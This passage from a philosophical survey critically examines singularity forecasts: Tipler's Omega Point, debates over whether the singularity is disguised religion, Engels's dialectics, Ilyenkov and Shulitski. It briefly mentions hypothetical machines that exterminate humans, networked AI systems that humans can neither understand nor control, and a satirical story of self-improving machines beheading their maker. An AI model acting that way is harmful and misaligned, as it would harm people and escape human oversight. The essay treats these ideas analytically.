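4. If event horizons cut parts of the collapsing universe off from one another, its entropy would have to fall to zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So there can be no event horizons, and this requires a closed universe, one with a finite volume.
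5. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless something steers it, and only living things could do so.
6. So life will survive to the end.

Tipler's Omega Point is the end of the universe, a singularity in the physicist's sense, with everything collapsed to a single point. He thinks life would steer the collapse so that light could travel round the whole universe infinitely many times, first in one direction and then in another. Infinitely many circuits can fit into a finite time, just as infinitely many doublings do in singular growth. The collapse would also release unlimited energy. Computers could therefore have infinitely many experiences before the end, and Tipler expects them to simulate every person who ever lived.

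Physicists dispute the second step. Martin Rees told Tipler at a conference that he and many others did not accept the proof that black hole evaporation would violate unitarity. Many physicists now think that the information escapes with the radiation, so black holes can evaporate without violating unitarity and the universe does not have to collapse. In the fifth step, Tipler argues that the known laws of physics would contradict one another unless living things did a particular job billions of years from now, and infers that they will do it. Most people who reached that result would suspect a mistake in the laws or in the calculation.

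In 1998, four years after Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality*, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler accepts that his theory is false if this continues for ever. He proposes that the acceleration depends on the excess of matter over antimatter, and that our descendants will remove this excess by using matter as fuel. The process he has in mind would convert all of the matter's mass into energy, whereas nuclear fusion in the Sun converts only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass. But the acceleration means that our descendants could never travel beyond about ten billion light years. Matter has to disappear everywhere, so Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist beyond that distance and do the same. He has no observations of these species or of the process, and infers both from the theory he is using them to defend.

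Tipler had expected an acceleration to occur while the universe was contracting. He called this expectation the worst mistake of his life in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, who had once dismissed the theory as untestable (Horgan 2024, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*). The mistake shows that the theory is at least partly testable, though Tipler kept the theory and changed the mechanism.

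Recent observations have made a collapse of the universe look slightly less unlikely. Most cosmologists have assumed that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is a cosmological constant, whose strength would never change. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) describes signs that it has changed, based on a map covering 11 billion years. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reports similar signs in a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) mentions a "remote possibility" that the expansion will reverse and end in a Big Crunch.

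A physicist writing for National Geographic advises much more caution, because the expansion would still be accelerating even if dark energy is weakening. A 2025 study that denied the acceleration was mistaken (Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026)). In any case, a Big Crunch would meet only one of Tipler's conditions. By his account, a collapse without living things to steer it would have event horizons and no Omega Point.

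### What an end would add to a forecast

If Teilhard or Tipler were right, a forecaster would have a reason, which no graph provides, to think that the process won't stop halfway. Wars and shortages could delay the end but not prevent it. This would support the claims of possibility and occurrence, at least for the end itself. It would support the claim about value only if the end is good, since a purpose can be harmful. Teilhard can say that the end is good because he takes it to be union with God.

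Tipler thinks we needn't worry even about machines that exterminate us. He told Horgan that such machines would know they could resurrect us later, and that anyone who can resurrect a person they have killed has a duty to do so. But people often neglect their duties, and we don't know whether these machines would recognise any. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot similarly criticises Tipler's claim that the Omega Point loves us as unjustified anthropomorphism.

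Knowing where evolution is heading does not tell us how fast it will proceed or when it will reach a given stage. Tipler's end is billions of years away and, if his proof worked, would be equally certain whether machines matched humans in 2030 or 2300. He told Horgan that he and Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030, but nothing in his cosmology implies that date.

It is also unclear whether the end requires a technological singularity on Earth. Steinhart points out that some civilisation somewhere is more likely to reach the later epochs than ours in particular. Even if our descendants had to reach those epochs themselves, they could do it through ten thousand years of steady work, without an intelligence explosion.

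### Direction without a goal

Most biologists reject the idea that evolution has a goal. Mutations occur regardless of what a species will need, and natural selection keeps those that help organisms survive and reproduce now. The first chordates, the group that includes all animals with backbones, lived more than half a billion years ago and did not evolve in order to produce humans. Selection can also make organisms simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had. The biologist Peter Medawar famously attacked *The Phenomenon of Man*, and the book's critics generally regard the changes Teilhard saw as improvements as adaptations.

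Tipler sets out this objection fairly and uses it to argue that intelligent life is rare. He cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of intelligence evolving on an Earthlike planet that already has single-celled life is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Nobody knows enough to calculate such a figure, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

Tipler answers that unitarity is itself a form of teleology. If the present state of the universe fixes the future, he argues, the future state equally fixes the present, so one can explain events by where they lead. The mathematics does work in both directions. In idealised, frictionless billiards, one could calculate the opening shot from the positions of the balls a minute later, but nobody would say that the balls moved in order to reach those positions. Every possible future fixes its past in this way, including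 one in which life dies out next year, so unitarity doesn't pick out any future as a goal.

A better reply is that evolution can have a direction without having a goal. Distantly related species often evolve similar solutions to similar problems, which biologists call convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved camera-like eyes, and crows and apes separately became good at solving puzzles. If intelligence is useful in many settings, it may evolve repeatedly without anything guiding evolution towards it.

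Complexity can rise even if it brings no advantage. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that because life began about as simple as it could be, it had much more room to become more complex than to become simpler. Suppose that 1,024 lineages start at the minimum complexity. In each period, every lineage has an equal chance of moving one step up or one step down, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of moving down. After ten periods, on average, about 672 lineages will be no more than two steps above the minimum, and one will have climbed all ten. Someone who looked only at the most complex lineage would see steady progress, even though most lineages stayed near the minimum, as bacteria have.

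Neither mechanism does everything that Teilhard's Omega does. Both make complex or intelligent life more likely but don't guarantee it, and a trend that nobody intended gives no reason to expect a good result. In the example, the record also rises more and more slowly, whereas progress accelerates under Kurzweil's law. Technology differs from biology because engineers do have goals, but those goals are the engineers' own, and people can change or abandon them.

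### Likeness to religion

Many critics think the singularity forecast is disguised religion. This charge combines three claims: that the forecast resembles religious belief, that it descends from religious belief, and that people believe it without adequate evidence. Only the third claim counts against the forecast's truth.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise Robert Geraci's comparison of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both divide the world into a better and a worse part, which for the engineers are mind and body, or machine and biology. Believers feel out of place in the present world, where bodies die and brains learn slowly. They expect to enter a glorious new world in a transformed state, which the engineers expect to reach by uploading their minds.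 Some Christians also expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before the final transformation, and Geraci finds a similar sequence in forecasts that technology will create an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life. Cole-Turner (2012) makes a related comparison with Hal Lindsey, an American author of popular books on the end times.

Proudfoot describes belief in software immortality as a kind of technological supernaturalism. She compares Kurzweil's remark about squinting at the sun with a prayer by the eleventh-century theologian Anselm, who could not look directly into the light where God dwells. She also cites psychological research on how people defend themselves against thoughts of death. But she adds that none of this shows that the forecast is false.

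A forecast can resemble an apocalyptic prophecy and still be sound. Scientists who warn that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and starve billions also describe the end of a world, but people should judge their warning by the physics of smoke. The comparison with religion fits some forecasters better than others. As Krüger notes, Jewish and Christian salvation depends on how people have lived, whereas Kurzweil offers immortality to everyone alive. Yudkowsky dreads superintelligence and doesn't promise anyone a heaven.

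Some defenders readily admit the connection to religion. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, holds that the singularity is compatible with religious views, though not itself a religion. Other defenders, including Bostrom and More, dislike the religious overtones as much as the critics do.

### Descent and two kinds of time

Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that these beliefs don't just resemble the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture but result from them. He notes that different approaches to AI are common in Japan. This fits his argument, although Japan differs from the West in many other ways too. Kurzweil may also have been influenced by Teilhard, since their stages are similar, but he doesn't say where he got his.

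Historians have long disagreed about where the idea of progress came from. The philosopher Karl Löwith thought that modern belief in progress was a secular version of the Christian history of salvation. Hans Blumenberg replied that it had developed independently and that the term "secularisation" carried hidden theological assumptions. More recent historians have found that in Britain and America belief in progress and Christian belief often went together. The eighteenth-century chemist and minister Joseph Priestley, for example, regarded scientific progress as part of God's plan.

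Krüger applies this finding to the singularity in a recent article that draws on Lorenz Trein and Helge Jordheim. They argue that a society can understand historical time in several ways at once, so religious time didn't simply give way to secular time. On Krüger's account, strictly secular forecasters and traditional theologians need each other as opponents, while Tipler and Kurzweil belong to a long line of people who combine the two views. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the singularity is really religious or really scientific.

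This history, like transhumanism's link to eugenics, doesn't show whether the forecast is true. In 1931 the physicist Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single primeval atom. Some of his colleagues disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, but later observations supported it.

### Whether the belief rests on faith

In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello framed the charge of disguised religion as a question of evidence. They asked what could justify believing in a momentous event that nobody has observed and that is distant in time. Their main examples were Christian miracles, and they argued that the singularity belongs in the same category. A strict rationalist would accept such an event only if it followed from certain premises, while an empiricist would accept weaker support from evidence.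 Without claiming that an intelligence explosion won't happen, they concluded that the case for it meets neither standard and that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith.

One of their arguments is that we can't be certain people will eventually build human-level AI. It is consistent to suppose that human minds can compute things no ordinary computer can, and if so, nobody could reach human level by programming ordinary computers. The argument is valid, but it only refutes a claim of certainty. The transhumanist Michael Anissimov replied that there was no good reason to think human minds have such powers. Vinge agreed that strict rationalism was no use here, and added that it was not much use anywhere outside mathematics. He recommended working with several scenarios and watching for signs of which one was coming true.

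Another objection comes from a participant in the online discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, who writes that if the three critics think a singularity is improbable, they should simply argue that it is. This is a little unfair, because someone can lack good reasons for a belief that is not improbable. But the objection does bring the dispute back to the evidence, which has changed since 2012.

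Bringsjord and his co-authors had proposed testing whether a machine could write a program when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought computers of the time could probably do this, and AI systems now do it routinely. The critics also complained that nobody had explained how a superhuman machine would differ from a human-level one. Vinge's minimum standard was a machine that could pass for human in conversation and then run much faster. He expected real superintelligence to involve much more than speed.

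The charge of faith is therefore much weaker against some beliefs than others. Someone who expects machines to surpass people in mathematics can now point to the AI-written papers of 2026, but those papers are very little evidence that the universe will wake up or that a computer at the end of time will bring back the dead.

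## Dialectical laws of nature and the next stage after humans

Friedrich Engels, Marx's friend and collaborator, thought that nature develops through conflicts within itself, according to general laws and without any purpose. Teilhard, by contrast, relied on God to give evolution a direction, and Tipler relied on the end of the universe. The Belarusian writer Boris Shulitski, who made the most ambitious attempt to apply Engels's laws to machines, concludes that humans are a passing stage and that computer systems come next. If he is right, a forecaster can expect a singularity without relying on religious faith or extrapolating a trend.

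### Engels's three laws

Hegel had treated dialectics as a set of laws of thought. Engels, in *Dialectics of Nature*, a collection of manuscripts that he never finished, objected that Hegel had forced these laws on nature instead of finding them there. He thought one could read them off from nature and human history, and he reduced them to three:

1. Quantity turns into quality, and quality into quantity.
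2. Opposites interpenetrate.
3. The negation is itself negated.

The first law is that a thing changes in kind only when it gains or loses matter or energy. Engels borrowed Hegel's example of water, which stays liquid as it warms until it turns to steam. He thought the law was most successful in chemistry. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms to methane gives ethane, a different substance, and repeating the step gives a series that runs from gases to solids. Engels also applied the law to hangovers, which are worse if the drink contains a little amyl alcohol, a relative of ordinary alcohol with a few more atoms.

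The second law concerns boundaries. Engels wrote that there are no "hard and fast lines" in dialectics and that "both this and that" is sometimes a better answer than "either-or". He found good examples in evolution. *Archaeopteryx* had a bird's feathers and a reptile's teeth, which made it hard to say where reptiles ended and birds began.

His best-known example of the third law is a grain of barley. He uses it in *Anti-Dühring*, an earlier polemic that the Marxist group Socialist Revolution recommends as the nearest thing to a handbook of Marxist philosophy. The grain germinates and disappears, and a plant takes its place, which is the first negation. The second negation occurs when the plant ripens, produces new grains and dies, leaving grain again but many times more than at the start.

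Engels also credited the first law with a successful prediction. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an undiscovered element below aluminium in his table, with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later another chemist found the element, gallium, whose atomic weight is 69.7. Engels called the prediction an "unconscious" application of Hegel's law. But Mendeleev got his figure from the measured weights of neighbouring elements, and the law would have fitted an atomic weight of 80 just as well.

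The law also has exceptions. Carvone, a molecule found in plant oils, comes in two mirror-image forms with the same atoms and energy, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Engels knew that the same atoms could form different substances. He counted this in the law's favour, because the number of atoms limits how many arrangements are possible. But the limit doesn't explain why two particular arrangements differ. Arrangement may matter just as much for machines. A better design might produce a new kind of mind from the hardware we already have, even if connecting more computers would not.

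### How labour made humans

In *The Part Played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man*, Engels applied his general outlook in detail to one change of stage, arguing that "labour created man himself". In his account, apes that climbed trees used their hands and feet for different jobs, so on the ground they began to walk upright. This freed their hands for making tools. Working together gave them something to say to one another, and the need to speak gradually changed their throats and mouths. Labour and speech then enlarged the brain, which improved both. Hunting, cooking and keeping animals gave the brain better nourishment.

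Fossils found in the twentieth century showed that human ancestors walked upright long before they had large brains, which was the order Engels expected. He also thought that children inherited the dexterity their parents had acquired through work, but biologists have since rejected that kind of inheritance.

The essay makes it easier to believe that tools could change their makers again, but Engels also warned in it against reading too much into the results. He wrote that every human conquest of nature has unintended effects, which often cancel the intended ones. People in Mesopotamia and Greece cleared forests for farmland and left the land dry and barren. In the Alps, Italians used up the pines on the southern slopes and so damaged their own dairy farming. These unintended effects don't amount to progress towards a higher stage.

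### Ilyenkov's highest form of matter

Engels believed that matter necessarily produces thinking beings wherever the conditions for them exist. In the 1950s the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov built a cosmology on this idea, but it was too unorthodox to publish at the time. According to *A Commentary on Evald Ilyenkov's Cosmology of the Spirit* (Vivaldi, 2017), it first appeared in a magazine in 1988, nine years after Ilyenkov's death, and in full in 1991. One of its sources was Fedorov's "common task" of using science to defeat death.

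Ilyenkov (2017), in *Cosmology of the Spirit*, argues as follows:

1. Matter is infinite in space and time and keeps producing thinking brains. There is therefore always one somewhere, and matter can no more lack thought than thought can exist without matter.
2. No form of matter higher than the thinking brain is possible.
3. Stars lose their heat to space. If this only ever went one way, an infinitely old universe would already be cold and dead.
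4. So some process must gather the lost energy again, though science has not found it.
5. Perhaps thinking beings do it. At the height of their powers they start a chain reaction that turns the cold matter around them into a glowing cloud, from which new stars and eventually new minds will form.

The reaction kills the beings who start it. Ilyenkov calls this repaying a debt to nature. A commentator quoted in Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* calls it "a gesture of self-destruction on the part of communist reason". Vivaldi reports that one hostile writer put Ilyenkov in a book about criminal philosophers for planning to destroy the universe.

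Ilyenkov called the work a phantasmagoria in its subtitle, so he may not have meant every step as science. The third step fails if the universe as we know it has a finite past, and the evidence now puts its hot, dense beginning about 13.8 billion years ago. Ilyenkov ruled out a beginning because he thought it would require a god. For the fifth step, he noted that splitting an atomic nucleus releases far more energy than burning a molecule, and inferred that breaking up ever smaller structures would release ever more energy, without limit. But a known law limits this trend, since no piece of matter can release more energy than its mass multiplied by the square of the speed of light.

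The second step matters most for the singularity. If something stood as far above thought as life stands above chemistry, nobody could understand its laws by thinking, and part of the world would be unknowable in principle. Ilyenkov thought this idea let God back in under another name and would make philosophy impossible.

That explains why a philosopher might hope there is nothing higher, but the hope isn't evidence, and Bostrom's comparison of human limits with a chimpanzee's suggests there could be. Ilyenkov's position also allows some kinds of superintelligence. A machine that proved theorems a million times faster than any mathematician, in steps a patient human could check, would still be thinking in his sense. His argument excludes only a mind that people could never understand, and Vinge's horizon and Roden's posthumans both allow for such a mind.

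When Soviet scientists took up AI in the 1960s, Ilyenkov opposed the idea that computers could think. *The philosophical disability of reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) describes a satirical story Ilyenkov published in 1968. A scientist named Adam Adamich builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a "thinking ear", learns to hear every sound on Earth. There is no sound in space, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines deal with such contradictions by inventing a Black Box that swallows them. In the end they decide that Adamich thinks too much, cut off his head and replace it with a memory device.

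The joke reflected the view that thinking does not happen inside a brain alone. People think by working with others and by using a language and culture that earlier generations made, and they learn by facing contradictions instead of deleting them. Building an artificial mind would therefore require building an entire machine civilisation. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that a single isolated computer could develop a mind. It is less of a difficulty for AI that learns from a vast amount of human writing, though Ilyenkov would probably have answered that reading about human life is different from taking part in it.

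Other Soviet Marxists used dialectics to reach the opposite conclusion. Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul argued in 1979 that cybernetics is dialectical because it describes systems that develop themselves, and development is dialectical. They added that if society produces consciousness, as Marxists believe, a model of the social system could reproduce it. Ilyenkov replied that a system which only regulates itself, like blood circulation, is not dialectical, because dialectics requires a relation to something outside the system. Both sides accepted Marx and Engels, so the doctrine alone could not settle whether a machine can think.

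### Shulitski's argument for a successor

In *The ideological foundations of technological singularity*, Shulitski (2019) tries to give the singularity a dialectical foundation, which he says nobody had done before. He self-published the book through Ridero. E. M. Soroko, a philosopher at the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus, wrote a preface that praises the approach but says neither science nor philosophy has yet answered the questions it raises.

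Shulitski starts from two axioms, that reality is dialectical throughout and that it always has structure. He then describes the world in terms of two substances, energy and information, and arranges it in levels, with humans on one of them. The argument for the singularity runs roughly like this:

1. Development is an endless process that keeps producing new and higher forms, including thinking ones. So humans are a transitional form.
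2. The most tangible result of history is the improvement of tools, from the stick in an ape-man's hand to supercomputers and AI.
3. Inner contradictions drive people to act, as psychoanalysis has shown.
4. Cybernetics shows where this activity leads, because it found that control and communication work in the same way in animals and machines. Inorganic devices could therefore organise themselves and take over the human work of ordering the world.
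5. The new level will arrive in a sudden leap, when networked computer systems turn into something that humans can neither understand nor control.

Shulitski calls these future systems "dynamic models of the New type", in contrast to humans, who are the old type. He expects a more radical event than Kurzweil does, because Kurzweil expects humans to improve themselves and be part of the next stage.

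Shulitski numbers the dialectical laws differently from Engels and gives each of them a job:

| Law | Engels's number | Shulitski's number | What Shulitski uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity turns into quality | 1 | 3 | The sudden leap to a new level |
| Opposites interpenetrate | 2 | 1 | Inner contradiction as the source of human energy |
| The negation is negated | 3 | 2 | The direction of development, towards a level that replaces humans |

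Shulitski's numbering matters because it turns the laws into a story in which a drive finds a direction and ends in a leap. Engels declined to discuss how the laws were connected, and claimed only that each held throughout nature. Shulitski also drops half of Engels's third law, the negation of the negation. In Engels's example, the second negation brings the barley back. Shulitski has machines negate humans, but it is unclear what a second negation would bring back.

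### Mantatov and Tutubalin's ally

Mantatov and Tutubalin (2018), two philosophers at a university in Ulan-Ude, in eastern Siberia, offer a more hopeful version in *Sustainable Development, Technological Singularity and Ethics*. They combine dialectics with systems theory and, like Shulitski, want people to stop seeing themselves as the centre of the universe. But they expect superintelligence to be humanity's ally in cosmic evolution and to help it achieve sustainable development, by which they mean humankind continuing to live in harmony with its surroundings for an indefinitely long time.

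Their optimism depends on what they call ethical rationalism, the view, going back to Socrates and Confucius, that intellect and morality are not separate. If that is true, a machine with much greater intellect should also be morally better. But many highly intelligent people have done terrible things, so the connection is loose at best, and it might be looser still in a machine that never depended on people's goodwill.

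Mantatov and Tutubalin are more careful than Shulitski about whether the singularity will happen. They admit that the idea is vulnerable because it means predicting a state of society that is unpredictable by definition. They also leave open whether superintelligence is inevitable, and suggest that a superintelligence might help us find out. They call the singularity "dialectically contradictory" because it brings both new opportunities and new dangers. But many ordinary technologies do the same, so this is no particular reason to expect a singularity.

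### From an endless process to machines

Shulitski's first premise depends on his definition of "development" as an endless process that generates new and higher forms. By that definition, humans could not be the last form. But the definition is not evidence that anything in the world develops this way. Ilyenkov accepted dialectics and still held that development has a highest point, after which matter falls back and starts again.

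A process may continue forever without passing a given level. Each term in the endless sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on is higher than the one before, but none reaches 1. Minds could likewise keep improving forever and stay below some ceiling.

Even if humans are transitional, they could die out without descendants, as the ammonites did, while other animals carried on. The next stage might be altered humans, another species, or minds on a different planet, and it might take fifty million years to appear. All of these outcomes are consistent with the premise that no stage is final.

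The improvement of tools is meant to single out machines. It is one of history's clearest trends, but languages, laws and scientific knowledge have also accumulated, and it is hard to say which result is the most lasting. Shulitski writes that the web now develops independently of people, like a living organism. But by Roden's standard the web still belongs to the human network, because it can't run without people. Better tools still need people to use them, and we would need a further argument to show that tools will one day work on their own.

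Psychoanalysis doesn't supply that argument, because Freud thought inner conflict could produce neuroses, art and wars, which makes such conflict a poor guide to where people are heading. Shulitski offers a better mechanism elsewhere in the book. He argues that violent conflict within and between societies favours the most productive ones, and with them the best technology. This resembles Vinge's argument from rivalry between states and firms. Shulitski's argument is the book's strongest support for expecting powerful machines, and it would work equally well without laws of dialectics.

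Cybernetics makes it more plausible that machines could do other things that living creatures do, since a thermostat and a human body both keep temperature steady by measuring it and correcting errors. But this similarity doesn't show whether machines will replace us. Engels himself remarked in *Anti-Dühring* that one can also negate a grain of barley by grinding it, and then no plant grows. Each kind of thing has to be negated in its own way for something to develop from it. We know that soil and water suit barley because farmers have tried them. We can't tell from the third law whether superintelligence would develop from humanity as the plant does from the grain, or destroy humanity as a millstone destroys the grain.

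### When the water boils

The claim that the change will be sudden rests on the first law, and Engels's own example of water turning to steam is a fair test of it. Suppose Maria puts a litre of water at 20 °C into a two-kilowatt kettle. If no heat escapes, the water will reach 100 °C in a little under three minutes. To work this out, she needs to know the amount of water, the kettle's power, the energy it takes to warm water by one degree, and water's boiling point. All of these come from measurement, and Engels's law adds only that steam is different in kind from water.

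Now suppose Maria knows the law and has a thermometer, but nobody has ever seen water boil. After two minutes the thermometer has gone from 20 °C to 77 °C. She can see how fast the temperature is rising, and she may feel sure that something new will happen eventually. But she can't tell whether it will happen at 80 °C, 100 °C or 300 °C, so she can't say when.

Boiling also depends on pressure, and Engels was careful to write that a liquid has a definite boiling point "at a given pressure". Water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest. Above roughly 220 times normal air pressure, it never boils, but changes smoothly from a liquid-like state to a gas-like one as it heats up. Window glass also softens gradually when heated and has no exact melting point. Adding energy can therefore change a thing's quality without a leap.

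A sharp threshold doesn't guarantee a fast change either. Once Maria's water reaches 100 °C, the kettle takes about nineteen more minutes to turn it all into steam, nearly seven times as long as it took to heat it.

The same information for machine intelligence is mostly missing:

| What a forecaster needs | Water | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity to measure | Temperature | Perhaps computing power, data or the number of connected machines |
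| A threshold | 100 °C at sea level | Unknown |
| Conditions that move the threshold | Air pressure | Probably design and training methods, perhaps others |
| The speed of approach | Set by the power of the kettle | Different for each candidate quantity |
| What happens at the threshold | Liquid turns to vapour | Shulitski says that humans cannot perceive it |

The last row makes the forecast particularly hard to check, because if humans can't perceive the new quality, they may be unable to tell whether the leap has happened, even afterwards.

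In the introduction to his book, Shulitski cites Kurzweil's forecast that the singularity may happen around 2045, and claims that his own picture of the world moves this forecast from futurology into science. But he doesn't use dialectics to derive the date. Kurzweil based it on his curve for the price of computing and his choice of a threshold, so the problems with both also affect the date.

Mantatov and Tutubalin quote the biologist P. Z. Myers, who thinks that farming, cities and writing together amounted to a singularity. These changes transformed human life, but they took thousands of years and did not produce a new species. If they count as a qualitative leap, the next one could be just as slow.

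### A scheme that fits every outcome

Karl Popper complained about this looseness in *What Is Dialectic?* (1940), long before anyone applied dialectics to AI. He granted that ideas sometimes develop through a conflict between thesis and antithesis that leads to a synthesis, but thought that trial and error described the process better. In his account, people propose a theory, find something wrong with it and try another, and a contradiction helps them only because they refuse to accept it.

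Dialecticians often say that contradictions exist in reality, so logic must accept them. Popper replied that anyone who accepts a contradiction can prove anything. Suppose it is both raining and not raining. Since it is raining, the statement "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese" is true. But it is also not raining, so the Moon must be made of cheese. SuperSummary's *Conjectures and Refutations*, a guide to the book in which Popper reprinted the essay, quotes him calling the dialecticians' case a "loose and woolly way of speaking". They tend to use "contradiction" for any conflict or tension, but two forces that pull in opposite directions don't contradict each other.

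Popper's other complaint is a stronger objection to the forecast. He argued that dialectics is vague enough to fit any development, so dialecticians never need to worry that events will refute them. This objection doesn't depend on his general case against laws of history, and it is easy to apply to the singularity. If machines suddenly overtook us, a dialectician could say that quantity had turned into quality. If they improved slowly for two hundred years, he could say that quantity was still building up. He could also describe the destruction of the data centres in a war as a negation, and their rebuilding by the survivors as the negation of the negation.

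Dialecticians have used the doctrine in very different ways. In the early 1950s, Soviet writers condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience incompatible with dialectical materialism. Twenty-five years later, Pushkin and Ursul presented cybernetics as part of dialectical materialism. Shulitski expects something higher than human thought, which Ilyenkov thought was impossible.

The philosopher David Dubrovsky was one of Ilyenkov's opponents. *Philosophy of Social Intercourse and Artificial Intelligence* (Rezaev and Tregubova, 2024) compares their dispute with Western disputes about AI from the same period. Dubrovsky later wrote that civilisation will approach a singular boundary by the middle of this century (quoted in Mantatov and Tutubalin). Beyond it he expects either the degradation and death of humankind or a qualitatively new stage of social organisation. He appeals to mathematical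 models for the date, but either outcome would fit a belief in dialectical leaps.

Some Marxists think Popper attacked a caricature. *What is Dialectic?* (Groisman, 2007) replies that thesis, antithesis and synthesis are only one part of a much more complex method. That correction is reasonable, since Engels's laws do contain more than this triad. But a more complex method can be just as hard to refute, and Popper's complaint applies unless its defenders say which events it rules out. *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (Cornforth, 1968), a book-length answer to Popper, treats Marxism as a scientific outlook whose ideas have to pass the same tests as any others. By that standard, Shulitski would have to name a result that would show that no leap is coming.

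Shulitski proposes a test of his picture of the world. He expects it to lead researchers to new technologies, especially materials that assemble themselves in response to very weak signals, and he writes that success would be indisputable evidence that the picture is correct. It would be some evidence if nobody else had reason to expect such materials, but chemists with no interest in dialectics have worked on self-assembly for decades. A new material would also give us very little evidence about whether computer networks will replace humankind.

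### Dialectics as a guide to research

The best defence of dialectics is that it helps researchers decide where to look, while the sciences make the predictions. Engels made a similar point in *Anti-Dühring*. He explained that calling the life of a barley plant a negation of the negation does not describe how barley in particular grows. He also insisted that Marx had first argued from history and economics that capitalism would end, and only then pointed out that the process fitted the law, rather than using the law as proof.

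A general outlook can help a scientist. Vivaldi mentions the Japanese physicist Shoichi Sakata, who called Engels's dialectics "the logic of nature" and thought its essential features would never be lost. In the 1950s Sakata proposed that many of the particles then known were combinations of just three, the proton, the neutron and the lambda particle. The proposal was wrong in detail, but it helped lead to the theory of quarks. It was useful because physicists could test it and replace the parts that failed. Reading Engels may have given Sakata the confidence to look for a deeper level of matter, but he could not have learned from Engels which particles he would find.

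AI researchers could use dialectics in the same way. Those who took the first law seriously would distrust forecasts that only extend past trends, and would look for points where a little more computing power or a slightly different design makes a machine behave quite differently. The labour essay would give them a reason to study how tools change the people who use them. If they found such a point, they could estimate when machines would reach it, though the estimate's accuracy would depend on their measurements.

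This defence provides very little support for a forecast of the singularity. It justifies keeping an open mind about whether human intelligence is the highest possible and watching for sudden changes, but it gives no reason to think that machines will surpass humans, or that they will do so soon.

Shulitski calls his axioms one possible key among others, and compares his two substances to phlogiston, an imaginary material that chemists once used to explain fire and later abandoned. He considers such ideas useful steps towards better theories, even if they don't last. But he also calls the leap of computer systems inevitable, and says that his is the only existing picture of the world from which one can predict the fate of civilisation. He derives the leap from provisional assumptions, so it is inevitable only if those assumptions are true.

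## Hegelian readings: the singularity as a stage of self-consciousness

Engels and Shulitski looked for dialectical laws in nature, whereas Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) was more concerned with how mind develops. Several recent writers use his work to ask what a singularity would mean for human or artificial minds. Cadell Last and Slavoj Žižek use it to make sense of the idea, Yuk Hui to explain what people should resist, and two philosophers in Tehran to argue that the singularity is necessary.

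### The servant and the plough

Hegel's word *Geist*, translated as "spirit" or "mind", covers both individual thinking and what people think together in their laws, languages and religions. He believed that mind comes to know itself through what it makes. Suppose a village has always settled disputes by custom, and the elders decide to write the customs down. They then notice that two of them conflict, so they have to ask what they had wanted the rules to achieve. They understand themselves better, but only because they first put their thinking into something outside their heads. Hegel's own example, in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), is a servant who works for a master. The master only uses up what the servant produces, but the servant comes to see his own abilities in the lasting things he shapes.

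Hegel also thought that means outlast the ends they serve. In *Science of Logic* he wrote that a plough is nobler than the enjoyments it makes possible. A farmer ploughs in order to eat, and the bread is gone by evening, but his daughter may still use the plough thirty years later. Hegel added that people's tools give them power over nature, while their ends, such as eating, keep them subject to it. The passage understandably appeals to people who write about machines, though a plough that outlasts its owner has not acquired purposes of its own.

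### An event made partly of ideas

In 2018 Last, who writes about the "global brain" that people and computers might form together, combined dialectics with cosmic evolution. He measures a thing's complexity by its distinctions, meaning how many kinds of parts it has, and its connections, meaning how closely those parts are tied together. The first stars, cells and human languages each brought a new kind of order. Last sees the singularity as a possible further level of complexity, with artificial minds as the new parts and digital networks as the new connections.

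So far this resembles Kurzweil's epochs and Teilhard's noosphere, but Last adds a role for ideas. A shared dream, such as heaven or utopia, can change what people do even though nobody can observe it. People act on what they imagine and perhaps make it real, and the result changes how they understand the world they started from. For example, industrial machinery led to thermodynamics, and physicists then began to describe the whole universe in terms of energy. Last also uses Kurzweil as an example, tracing his hopes of immortality to the fear of death and connecting his ideas with organisations that are now building the next generation of AI. He thinks they are unlikely to stop before they have gone as far as they can.

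How far they can go depends on more than ideas. From the 1570s onwards, the hope of finding a Northwest Passage to Asia sent many expeditions into the Arctic, and many ships and lives were lost. Roald Amundsen was the first to sail through, in 1906. That shared hope explains why the expeditions set out, but the ice had much more influence on when one of them succeeded.

Like Shulitski, Last does not derive his date from his dialectic. He expects computing capacity to exceed that of all human minds before the middle of the century, based on Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns. If computing power doubled half as often, the wait would be twice as long, but his argument about distinctions, connections and shared dreams would not need to change.

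His most speculative suggestion is that observers may one day help to bring about the laws of physics, so that the singularity and the Big Bang would form a loop. He offers no equations or test for this. His later statements are more cautious. In *Technological Singularity as Idea*, Last (2025) notes that apparently exponential growth may be the steep part of an S-curve. He now recommends dialectics as a way to keep thinking about the present without projecting onto a future that nobody can predict, and if that is its purpose, it would not provide a date for the singularity.

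### A self that needs distance

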